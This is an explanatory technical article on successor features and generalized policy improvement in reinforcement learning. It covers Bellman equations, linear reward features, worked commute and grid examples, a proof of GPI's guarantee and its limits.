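# Successor features and generalized policy improvement: composing reinforcement learning policies at scale

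## Reinforcement learning and the idea of reusing policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Successor features and generalized policy improvement are two techniques that let an agent reuse behaviours it has already learned when it faces a new goal. Successor features are forecasts of measurable things, such as distance walked or objects collected, from which the agent can work out how well each old behaviour would serve the new goal. Generalized policy improvement then combines the old behaviours by choosing, at every moment, the action that scores highest under any of them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) joined the two techniques at the AI company DeepMind in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, and other researchers have since built larger agents on the same principle.

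If a goal is a short list of numerical weights, such as a positive weight on speed and a negative weight on energy use, a person could redirect a trained agent by changing the weights, with no further training. Whether this is reliable for a large agent depends on what the theorems guarantee and how much of that guarantee still holds when neural networks estimate the values involved.

### States, actions and rewards

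Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. The transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each transition also yields a reward, r, which is a single number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

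The agent tries to collect a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In an example from Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, which makes the quicker route slightly better. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Small errors in an agent's estimates can accumulate in the same way, which is why the factor 1/(1 − γ) also appears in the guarantees for combined policies.

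Most of what follows uses the action value Q^π(s, a), which is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The action a need not be the one π would choose, so action values show what a single departure from the policy would gain or lose.

In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) explain their methods using the example of a commute to work that passes a café. A simplified version, with invented numbers, has three states: home, the café, and the office, where the journey ends.

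| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Take the main road | Office | −2 |
| Home | Walk to the café | Café | −1 |
| Café | Queue for coffee | Office | +3 |
| Café | Walk past | Office | −1 |

Suppose a policy walks to the café and then past it, and γ is 0.9. At the café, walking past has value −1 and queuing has value 3. At home, taking the main road has value −2, and walking to the café has value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, because the policy then walks past.

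### The Bellman equation and policy improvement

The −1.9 is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The same relation holds for every state, action and policy, and it bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here E is the average over the next states s′ that the dynamics can produce. The Bellman equation relates each value to the values one step later, so an agent can learn from single steps of experience without waiting for later rewards.

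Once the agent has the values of a policy, it can look for a better one. In the commute, the numbers at the café favour queuing, 3 against −1. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q^π in every state is "greedy" with respect to Q^π. Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that the greedy policy, π′, is at least as good as the original everywhere:

Q^π′(s, a) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and action a.

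If the agent takes the greedy action once and then goes back to π, the value cannot fall, because π's own action was among the candidates and the greedy action scored at least as high. The same argument applies from the second state onward, so taking the greedy action at the second step too cannot lower the value either. Repeating this at every step turns π into π′ without lowering the value at any stage. In the commute example, the greedy policy queues for coffee, which raises the value of setting out for the café from −1.9 to −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7.

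The theorem compares the new policy only with the old one, and the new one may still be far from optimal. With finitely many states and actions, alternating between evaluation and improvement eventually reaches an optimal policy, but each round requires evaluating the new policy. The inequality also assumes exact values. Generalized policy improvement keeps the greedy step but uses each action's highest value under any policy in a stored set.

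### What a deep network approximates

A table of action values is fine for three states. It is hopeless for a robot whose state is a camera image, because the agent will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which takes in the state and returns an estimate Q_θ(s, a) for each action, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. In deep Q-learning, a standard method, the agent takes a step, observes the reward and the next state, and nudges its estimate towards the target

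r + γ max Q_θ(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Because of the maximum, the network approximates the values of the best policy for that reward.

With a table and known dynamics, each full round of Bellman updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the correct values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that deep reinforcement learning still uses the Bellman equation, but with a network's approximation, random samples, and targets that contain the network's own current estimates. The agent's policy also generates the data, so the network gets little practice on states that the policy rarely visits. This matters for reuse because a combination of old policies can reach states that none of them visited often.

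Training of this kind takes a long time. Barreto and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an agent typically needed several weeks' worth of uninterrupted play to learn a single Atari video game, while people in some cases reached the same level in fifteen minutes. The people brought a lifetime of other skills to the game, but the agents of that time usually started each task from nothing.

A small change in the reward often requires more than a small correction. Suppose the traveller in the commute example is late for a meeting, so queuing at the café now brings −3 instead of +3. Only the café's reward has changed, but the stored value at home is now wrong too. Following the coffee policy from home is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7, while the table still holds 1.7. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Predictive representations*, a review that spans AI and neuroscience.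 A value sums up long-run consequences, so a local change in the environment alters values far away, and the agent has to relearn all of them.

The policy of walking past the café, which was pointless before, is now the best available. Its value is still −1.9, compared with −2 for the main road. An agent that had discarded it after finding a better policy would have to learn it again.

An agent can avoid relearning by learning a model of the dynamics and simulating the consequences of each action under the current reward. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are more flexible, but good models are hard to learn in complicated environments and planning with them takes a lot of computation. Successor features are a compromise. The agent stores summaries of the future, as it does with action values, but keeps several quantities separate so that it can reweight them when the goal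 changes.

### The transfer problem

In the 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues keep the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor of the decision process fixed and vary only the reward function, so each reward function defines a task. Their examples are an animal that values food and water differently as it gets hungry or thirsty, and a producer whose factory runs steadily while the prices of its goods change. Giving a robot a heavier arm does not create a new task under this definition, because it changes the effects of the robot's actions.

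The agent trains on some tasks and then receives a new reward. The authors judge it by the value of the policy it follows once it has that reward, before any learning on the new task. They also require that an agent trained on a larger set of tasks do at least as well on the new one, from every state, as it would have done after training on only part of the set. Many ordinary methods fail this requirement because a network that learns a new task can get worse at an old one.

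More recent work calls a stricter version of the problem zero-shot reinforcement learning. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out both further training and explicit planning once the new reward arrives, because either would produce behaviour that the agent had not already encoded. The field also forbids "substantial computation", which is vague, so they suggest as a reference point that, in the strictest sense, the computation needed to obtain a policy should not grow with the number of policies the agent has encoded. Searching a library of stored policies does not meet this standard, because doubling the library doubles the number of evaluations. They treat such searches as borderline, which is reasonable because picking among known behaviours is much closer to recall than to planning.

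In practice, adapting to a new reward can take very little computation. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes this as a key advantage of methods based on successor features, because often the only remaining step is a simple regression that fits weights to examples of the new reward.

### Where the two ideas came from

The first precursor is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) proposed in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* as a way to describe states by what tends to follow them. States that lead to similar futures should have similar descriptions, even if they look different. In the simplest case, a state's description lists the expected discounted visits to every other state under a fixed policy. Multiplying those visits by the reward at each state and adding the results gives the state's value. The other line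 of work combined controllers. In their 2020 article, Barreto and colleagues trace it to Rodney Brooks's layered robot controller of 1986 and, for versions that use value functions, to the 1997 doctoral theses of Mark Humphrys and Jonas Karlsson. They date transfer between tasks to work by Satinder Singh in 1992. Daniel Bernstein reused old policies on new tasks in 1999, but his method had to relearn each policy's evaluation every time. The closest earlier method came from Neville Mehta and colleagues in 2008, whose agent evaluated stored policies under new reward weights, then chose one at the start and kept it. The DeepMind paper, which appeared in 2016 and was presented at NIPS in 2017, extended Dayan's idea from lists of states to general features that a network can learn, and Bellman's theorem from one policy to many. Unlike Mehta's agent, its agent could switch between policies at every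 step.

### Three claims about a combined policy

Someone who reports that a combined policy "works" on a new task may mean that it is no worse than the stored policies, that it is close to the best possible policy for the new reward, or that it does what the person who set the weights wanted, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The best-supported claim is that the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. Barreto and colleagues prove this for exact action values. But the result guarantees little when the stored policies are all poor. For example, if they all drive a robot into a wall, the combined policy can do the same and still satisfy the theorem.

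A second theorem in the 2016 paper limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the best policy, and the limit loosens as the new task's weights move away from those of the nearest task the agent has solved. Di Ventura and colleagues attribute the loss to gaps in the library, rewards that the features cannot express, and errors in the learned estimates. In an experiment in Barreto and colleagues' 2020 article, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid learned one policy that seeks coffee and another that seeks food, and then had to seek coffee while avoiding food. The combined policy did reasonably well at once, although the agent had never learned to avoid anything. An ordinary Q-learning agent that trained on the new task started far behind but eventually overtook it, which shows that the combined policy was useful but not optimal. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement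 Learning* (2025) still lists consistently near-optimal performance among the challenges for zero-shot methods.

Both theorems take the reward as given, but people often write rewards that don't capture what they want. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture many and lose the game, and an optimal policy for that reward would do so more reliably than a mediocre one. The error terms in Di Ventura and colleagues' analysis include the gap between the stated reward and its closest match in the features, but not the gap between the stated reward and the intention behind it. To find that second gap, someone has to watch what the agent does or score it on something the reward leaves out. Most benchmarks score an agent with the same reward it was given, so a high score is evidence of optimality but little evidence that the agent does what the person intended.

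## Rewards as weighted features, and successor features

An agent can work out what an old policy is worth under a new reward, without relearning anything, if two conditions hold. The reward must be a weighted sum of quantities that the agent measures at every step, and the agent must have stored forecasts of those quantities instead of forecasts of the reward itself. The first condition is an equation:

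r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The features φ are a list of d numbers describing the step from state s to state s′ under action a. The weight vector w also has d numbers, and the dot means to multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. If rewards are partly random, the equation only has to hold for their average. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest thinking of features as salient events that the agent may want or want to avoid.

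In one experiment from the 2016 paper by Barreto and colleagues, an agent moves through four rooms containing twelve objects of three classes and tries to reach a goal region. There are four features. Three correspond to the object classes, and each equals 1 when the agent lands on an object of its class and 0 otherwise. The fourth equals 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The goal's weight is always 1, and the other three weights are random values between −1 and 1 that change with each new task. The weights (0.5, −1, 0, 1), for example, describe the task of collecting the first class of object, avoiding the second, ignoring the third and finishing at the goal.

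### From rewards to action values

Write r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards on the first, second and third steps after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ for the feature lists on those steps. The action value then unfolds in four moves:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

= E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ]

= E[ (φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …) · w ]

= E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w

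= ψ^π(s, a) · w

The first move replaces each reward with its weighted features, and the second factors out w. The third takes w outside the average by linearity of expectation, which says that the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. This works because w is the same at every step and in every possible future. If the traveller's taste for coffee changed at random along the way, the weights would have to stay inside the average and could not be separated from the features.

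The last step defines the successor features ψ^π(s, a), which are d numbers, one for each feature. Each is the expected discounted sum of that feature when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. This separates how the world responds to the policy, which is captured entirely by ψ, from the preferences that define the reward, which are captured entirely by w.

### A commute under two sets of weights

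The 2020 article by Barreto and colleagues applies this to a commute with two cafés and three known routes to the office. One route has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee and five-star food. Without discounting, that route's successor features from home are (4, 3, 5).

Suppose the traveller has already eaten and is in a hurry, so that distance matters 50% more than coffee and food does not matter at all. The weights are (−1.5, 1, 0), and the route is worth

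(−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = −3.

On another day the traveller is hungry and cares about food as much as coffee. The weights become (−1.5, 1, 1), and the same route is worth

(−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 5) = 2.

The agent has multiplied the same three numbers by different weights, without learning anything in between. The article calls this generalised policy evaluation.

An agent that had stored only the value −3 could not have done this, because different routes can have the same value. A route of length 2 with no coffee or food is also worth −3 to the traveller in a hurry, and it is still worth −3 to the hungry one.

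Successor features require more storage. With three routes out of home and three features, the agent stores nine numbers for home instead of three. It also has to forecast food even while food has no weight, because it can't use a quantity in a later reward if it didn't forecast that quantity during training.

### Learning the forecasts one step at a time

Successor features obey a Bellman equation of their own. Splitting the sum into its first step and everything after gives

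ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation for action values, with features in place of rewards. It consists of d separate equations, one per feature, each with that feature as the reward. (The 2016 paper puts the first term outside the average, which is correct only when the next state is certain. The 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues puts it inside.) If one of the features is the reward of some task, the matching entry of ψ is the policy's action value on that task.

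Any method that learns action values from single steps can therefore learn successor features too. The simplest is temporal-difference learning, which nudges each estimate towards a target, much as deep Q-learning does:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α [ φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′.

For one such update, split the length-4 route into two legs of length 2, with the coffee and food arriving at the end of the first. The split and the starting estimates are invented. The agent currently has (3, 1, 5) for setting out from home and, correctly, (2, 0, 0) for the leg from the café to the office. It walks the first leg and observes the features (2, 3, 5). With γ = 1 and α = 0.1:

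- The target is (2, 3, 5) + (2, 0, 0) = (4, 3, 5).
- The error is (4, 3, 5) − (3, 1, 5) = (1, 2, 0).
- The new estimate is (3, 1, 5) + 0.1 × (1, 2, 0) = (3.1, 1.2, 5).

Under the hurried traveller's weights, this moves the value of setting out from −3.5 to −3.45. Ordinary temporal-difference learning on the reward would make the same change. The first leg brings a reward of (−1.5 × 2) + 3 = 0 and the second is worth −3, so the target is −3, and the value moves a tenth of the way there from −3.5, which is 0.05. When the estimates are stored in a table, learning successor features is the same process as learning a value, applied to every feature at once.

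As long as the policy stays fixed, the update uses no rewards or weights, so the agent can learn ψ before anyone has chosen a goal. It can also learn from transitions generated by a different policy. In the 2016 paper, the agent minimises the squared error between target and estimate over whatever transitions it has collected, and only a′ has to be the action that the stored policy would choose. An agent working on one task can therefore keep refining its estimate of ψ for a policy it learned on another.

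*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* gives two losses for training a neural network to predict ψ. One compares ψ with its target feature by feature, and the other trains only the weighted sum, as an ordinary action value. The second is less demanding, but it allows errors in separate features to cancel under the training weights, and those errors might not cancel under different weights. If w will be changed to steer the agent, the accuracy of each entry of ψ matters, including entries whose weight has so far been zero.

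### One-hot features and the successor representation

Dayan's successor representation, the list of expected discounted visits to every state, is a special case of successor features. In this case φ is one-hot, meaning that each state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted sum of each feature then equals the expected discounted visits to its state, so ψ is the successor representation. The weight on each feature is the reward in its state, so ψ · w multiplies visits by rewards, as Dayan's method does.

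These features can express any reward that depends only on the state, as Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale*. In the previous section's simplified commute, however, the reward also depended on the action. Queuing for coffee brought +3 and walking past brought −1. Features that mark only the state cannot represent this difference, because both actions lead from the café to the office.

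The 2016 paper therefore also considers a one-hot feature for every transition, meaning every combination of state, action and next state. The simplified commute has four transitions: taking the main road, walking to the café, queuing, and walking past. Their original rewards, in that order, are w = (−2, −1, 3, −1). With γ = 0.9, the policy that walks to the café and queues has successor features (0, 1, 0.9, 0) for setting out from home towards the café, because it makes the second transition immediately and the third transition one step later. The value of setting out towards the café under this policy is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7.

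When the traveller is late, the third weight changes from 3 to −3. The same multiplication then gives the new value at home, −3.7, whereas a table of action values would have to be relearned.

One-hot features become impractical in larger environments. In the four-room environment, each of the twelve objects is either present or already collected, which gives 4,096 combinations before counting the agent's continuous position. Four features are still enough, because the reward depends on only a small part of this information. More generally, Barreto and colleagues note that transitions that never carry a reward don't need their own features.

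*Reward Bases*, a neuroscience paper on agents that seek several types of reward, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes its model as a compressed successor representation that keeps only the relevant reward dimensions. One test environment is a room of 6 by 6 cells with three types of object. The full successor representation takes 1,296 numbers to record visits from every cell to every cell, while the compressed one takes 108, one forecast per object type in each cell. The paper finds that the two models perform equally well when the rewards change, and that the compressed one needs much less computation.

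### Between a single value and a model

A model-free agent stores values or a policy without representing how the world works, while a model-based agent learns the dynamics and plans with them. As the 2020 article notes, both would choose the same route to the office for a fixed set of preferences. They differ in what they have to do when something changes. The table compares them with successor features for a world of n states and m actions.

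| What the agent stores | How many numbers | After a new reward | After a change in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values of one policy | n × m | Relearn the values | Relearn the values |
| Successor features of one policy | d × n × m | Replace w | Relearn ψ |
| Model of the dynamics | up to n² × m | Plan again | Correct the changed transitions, then plan again |

With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 3 features, these come to 4,000, 12,000 and up to 4 million numbers. Networks do not store tables, but the comparison still shows how much each agent has to represent.

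Where successor features fall between the other two depends on the number of features. If the reward is the only feature, they are ordinary action values. At the other extreme, one feature per state makes d equal to n, and the table of successor features becomes as large as the model. It then also contains the same information. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that each transition matrix corresponds to exactly one successor representation conditioned on an action. If Ψ is the matrix of discounted visits under a policy, counting the starting state, and Ψₐ is the same matrix when the agent takes action a first, then

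Ψₐ = I + γ Pₐ Ψ,

where I is the identity matrix and Pₐ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action a. The matrix Ψ always has an inverse, so anyone who knows Ψ and Ψₐ can solve for Pₐ.

In that extreme case the agent loses no information about the dynamics, although it would need to invert a matrix to recover the individual transitions. It loses information when it uses fewer features. The three numbers for a route to the office do not show which streets the route follows, so an agent with only those numbers cannot plan a new route.

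### Whether the linear form is restrictive

The 2016 paper calls the equation r = φ · w "not restrictive" because it makes no assumptions about the features. If one feature is the reward itself, the equation holds exactly with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others. Di Ventura and colleagues make the same observation for any single reward function.

The argument is valid, but it depends on choosing the features after seeing the reward. An agent that will be given new goals has to choose its features first, because it needs them to learn ψ. If its only feature is the reward for coffee, it can represent positive and negative multiples of that reward, but nothing about food. In general, the rewards that d fixed features can express form a space of at most d dimensions. In the 2018 paper, several of the same researchers described the linear form as a constraint on the tasks that the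 original method covers.

A fixed set of features can still cover every reward if the world is finite and each transition has its own feature, but then the agent loses the efficiency that made successor features attractive. With fewer features, the agent can represent a goal exactly only if its reward lies in the span of those features. The four-room environment is built so that its goals meet this condition, but a designer who does not know the future goals cannot be sure that they will. For a reward outside the span, the agent can at best use the closest weighted sum of the features.

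Even the right features are not enough if the reward depends on them non-linearly. Suppose one café always serves three-star coffee, while another serves five-star coffee half the time and one-star coffee otherwise. The expected number of stars is 3 at both, so this entry of ψ is the same. If the reward is 1 for a coffee of at least four stars and 0 otherwise, the first café is worth 0 and the second 0.5, but any weight on the stars gives both the same value. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) handles such rewards by predicting the probability of each combination of feature values instead of their average.

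A simpler solution is to add a feature that equals 1 when the coffee has at least four stars. Mertens and colleagues note that any non-linear function of a single step's features can itself become a feature, with a weight of 1. Their example is a car collision, where the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact. Adding a feature works for effects within one step, but not for goals that depend non-linearly on a total built up over time. Someone also has to think of the new feature. If the need for it is discovered only after training, the agent has to learn an extra entry of ψ for every stored policy.

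So whoever selects the features limits the goals that a person can later give the agent through w.

### One policy and one set of dynamics

Successor features describe what happens when a particular policy acts in a particular world. If either changes, the numbers are out of date.

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the dependence on the policy with a small maze. From one starting state, the expected discounted number of visits to another state on the way to the goal is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it follows the optimal policy.

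The forecasts depend just as much on the dynamics. If roadworks add 3 to the distance between the café and the office, the forecast of 4 stored at home should become 7, even though nothing near home has changed. The agent has to relearn that forecast and every other one that includes that stretch of road. Action values have the same problem when a reward changes. Successor features solve it for rewards but not for dynamics. Lehnert and Littman describe the standard method as one that transfers between rewards but assumes fixed transitions. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) generalizes the method so that it separates values from the dynamics as well.

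Even when the dynamics stay the same, changing the weights only re-evaluates the old policy and does not produce the best policy for the new reward. If the late traveller has only the successor features of the policy that queues, acting greedily on the new values leads to the main road, which is a large improvement and requires no extra learning. But the agent misses the slightly better plan of walking past the café, because its forecast for setting out is based on queuing. If it had also kept the successor features of the policy that walks past, (0, 1, 0, 0.9) from home, it would have found that plan by the same multiplication.

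## How generalized policy improvement combines policies

An agent that has kept several old policies can evaluate all of them under new weights and see which plan is best. Generalized policy improvement, or GPI, turns this comparison into a rule for acting. The agent needs a library of n policies, π₁ to πₙ, the successor features of each, and a weight vector w. In every state s it does the following:

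1. For each policy πᵢ and each action a, multiply the successor features by the weights: Qᵢ(s, a) = ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w.
2. For each action, keep the highest value under any policy: Q_max(s, a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).
3. Take the action with the highest Q_max, breaking ties in any way.
4. Observe the next state and return to step 1.

In their 2020 article, Barreto and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the decision that gives the highest total reward if the agent then follows the best stored policy. The agent repeats this comparison in the next state, where it may select a different policy.

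With n policies, m actions and d features, each decision takes n × m dot products of length d. For example, ten policies, four actions and three features require 40 dot products, or 120 multiplications. Getting the successor features usually takes more computation, because the agent has to look them up or run a neural network to estimate them. The work grows in proportion to the number of policies in the library. The agent also has to compare every action, which is impossible when the actions form a continuous range, such as motor forces.

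Without successor features, generalized policy improvement would hardly be worth using. Barreto and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that n old policies would have to be evaluated from scratch on the new task, where they might be mediocre, and that the same effort could instead produce a sequence of n steadily improving policies.

### A worked example

The following small environment has two features, coffee and food. There is no discounting, and every episode ends within three steps.

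| State | Action | (Coffee, food) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | (1, 0) | M |
| Start | Right | (0, 2.5) | End |
| M | a | (0.5, 0) | End |
| M | b | (0, 2) | End |
| M | c | (0, 0) | N |
| N | x | (0.45, 0) | End |
| N | y | (0, 1.95) | End |
| N | z | (0.4, 1.9) | End |

The library holds two policies. The coffee policy is optimal when only coffee counts. It goes left, takes a at M, and would take x at N. The food policy is optimal when only food counts. It goes right, and would take b at M and y at N. The food policy never reaches M from the start, but the agent still uses its choice there to work out what going left would be worth.

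Now the goal changes to w = (1, 1), so coffee and food count equally. From the start, the coffee policy returns 1.5 and the food policy 2.5. The agent computes these action values:

| State and action | Coffee policy | Food policy | Q_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, left | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Start, right | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| M, a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M, b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M, c | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
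| N, x | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| N, y | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| N, z | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

At the start, the agent goes left, because going left and then following the food policy is worth 1 + 2 = 3. At M it takes b. It collects one unit of coffee and two of food, for a return of 3, which neither stored policy achieves.

GPI can do more than alternate between policies. On this path the agent makes the coffee policy's move first and the food policy's move second, but at N it would take z, which neither policy would choose. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that the combined policy can select an action that no stored policy would select in that state, so switching between the stored policies cannot always reproduce it.

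### What the second policy adds

In the table of values, the food policy's value is at least as high as the coffee policy's in every row, so Q_max equals the food policy's values. For this goal, ordinary policy improvement on the food policy alone would also have returned 3.

GPI becomes useful when the weights change. With w = (−1, −1), the agent should avoid both coffee and food, and the coffee policy now has the higher values. The next table compares GPI with ordinary policy improvement applied to each policy separately.

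| Weights | Better stored policy, unchanged | Coffee policy, improved | Food policy, improved | GPI | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.5 | −1.45 | −2.5 | −1.45 | −1.45 |

Improving only the coffee policy does badly on the first goal, and improving only the food policy does badly on the second. GPI matches the better of the two on each goal, without anyone having to know in advance which old policy will suit it.

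Combining stored policies can also help within a single task if no one policy has the highest value in every state. Barreto and colleagues give this as the condition for strict improvement. The combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy in each state, so for every stored policy there is at least one state from which the combined policy does better. If one policy is best everywhere, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement, as it did for w = (1, 1).

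### Why the combined policy is no worse than any stored one

The proof applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to Q_max. Let π be the combined policy, and let T be one Bellman backup under π. T takes any table of action values Q and returns a new one:

(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ].

The first thing to show is that applying T to Q_max never lowers an entry. In the next state s′, π chooses the action with the highest Q_max. That value is at least as high as Q_max for the action that a stored policy πᵢ would choose, which in turn is at least as high as πᵢ's own value for it:

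Q_max(s′, π(s′)) ≥ Q_max(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ≥ Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)).

Substituting this into the backup gives

(TQ_max)(s, a) ≥ E[ r + γ Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ] = Qᵢ(s, a).

The equality on the right is the Bellman equation for πᵢ. Since the inequality holds for every policy in the library, it also holds for the maximum of their values, so TQ_max ≥ Q_max everywhere.

Raising the entries of a table can never lower the result of a backup. A second backup therefore gives values at least as high as the first, a third at least as high as the second, and so on. As with any Bellman update, each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the sequence converges to Q^π. A sequence that starts at Q_max and never falls must end at or above it:

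Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) for every state s and action a.

In the worked example, a single backup is enough. It raises the value of c at M from 1.95 to 2.3, because the combined policy would take z at N, and it leaves every other entry unchanged. (The example has no discounting, but its backups still settle because every episode ends.)

The proof does not use features or weights, and the stored policies do not have to be optimal for any task. It requires all the values to be exact and to refer to the same reward and dynamics. With estimated values, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the approximation error.

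Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* that if Q^π equals Q_max everywhere, then the combined policy π is optimal. This is because Q_max would then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which every later action is the highest-valued one. So if π is not optimal, its value must exceed Q_max somewhere. That need not help the agent in practice. In the example, only the value of c at M rises, and the agent never takes c.

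### Why it misses the last 0.3

The best plan for w = (1, 1) is to go left, take c and then take z, which returns 1 + 0 + 2.3 = 3.3. GPI goes left but then takes b, because b is worth 2 and the agent's estimate for c is only 1.95.

The value of 1.95 for c is correct only if the agent follows the food policy after c and takes y at N. In fact, the agent would repeat the comparison at N and take z, so c is worth 2.3. The agent's values for M do not account for the better choice it would make one step later.

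GPI considers taking any action once and then following a stored policy. The best plan here departs from both stored policies twice in a row, first with c and then with z. Taking c looks like a loss unless the agent already expects to take z next.

An agent that planned two steps ahead from M would find z, but it would need a model of the dynamics. Thakoor and colleagues place GPI between greedy improvement of one policy, which takes little computation but may achieve little, and full planning, which takes a lot of computation but can find very good policies. Their method moves GPI closer to planning by also evaluating policies that follow one stored policy for a random number of steps and then switch to another. The agent doesn't have to execute these switching policies or learn about them separately, because it can evaluate them from learned models of which states each stored policy tends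 to visit.

This extension needs an extra condition because the proof above assumed that a stored policy stays the same after one step, whereas the remainder of a switching policy may be a different policy. Thakoor and colleagues recover the guarantee by requiring the collection to contain every such remainder, and they give a counterexample showing what can go wrong without this condition. Their method could find a plan that follows one stored policy for a while and then another, but it would not find the missing 0.3 here, because neither stored policy ever takes z.

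The option keyboard of Barreto, Borsa and colleagues offers a different solution, in which a learned "meta-policy" chooses the weights that GPI uses in each state (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*). If it always chose the true weights, the result would be plain GPI. In the example, it could use (1, 1) at the start and at N, but (−1, −1) at M. The second pair gives values at M of −0.5 for a, −2 for b and −0.45 for c, so the agent takes c and goes on to collect the full 3.3.

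This solution requires more training and makes the weights harder to interpret. At M, the agent acts on weights that describe an aversion to coffee and food, although the goal is to collect both. Someone monitoring only those weights would misunderstand the agent's goal.

### A larger library can return less

The guarantee improves as the library grows, because adding a policy can only raise Q_max. But the combined policy itself can get worse, as an extension of the example shows. Barreto and colleagues (2016) say that it performs at least as well as one built from any subset of the library, but this does not follow from the theorem and can be false.

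Suppose a library holds only the policy optimal for w = (0.2, 1). This policy goes right, and it would take b at M and z at N. Under the new weights (1, 1), GPI goes left, because left followed by b is worth 3. At M, c followed by z is worth 2.3, so the agent takes c and ends with the optimal return of 3.3.

Now suppose the agent can also take an unrewarded detour from the start to a shop, where it can take either (3.1, 0) or (0, 1). The stored policy would take the food, so the detour's value under that policy and the new weights is 1, and GPI still goes left and returns 3.3. Adding the policy that is optimal for coffee alone, which would take the 3.1 units of coffee, raises the detour's estimated value to 3.1. This exceeds the 3 that the agent expects from going left, so it takes the detour and returns 3.1 instead of 3.3.

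Adding the new policy raised the guaranteed return from 3 to 3.1 but lowered the actual return from 3.3 to 3.1. Before the addition, the agent's return was higher than its own values predicted, and the theorem does not guarantee that this excess will remain when a policy is added.

### Choosing one policy at the outset

A simpler way to use a library is to pick the best stored policy for the new weights w and follow it to the end. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) call this a set-max policy in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*. The agent averages each policy's successor features over the possible starting states, takes the dot product of each average with w, and keeps the policy with the highest result. With n policies and m actions, this takes n dot products in total, whereas GPI takes n × m at every step.

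In the worked example, the set-max policy computes two dot products, chooses the food policy and earns a return of 2.5. GPI computes four dot products at the start and six at M, and earns a return of 3.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that GPI is never worse than a set-max policy with the same library. From any state, the combined policy's value is at least the highest Q_max among the available actions, which is at least what any single stored policy would achieve from there. This holds from every starting state, so it also holds on average. They compared the two methods on a 10-by-10 grid with four classes of item to collect or avoid, using libraries of increasing size, and GPI did better. The test favoured GPI somewhat, because the researchers used the worst weights for the set-max policy and had no way to compute the worst weights for GPI.

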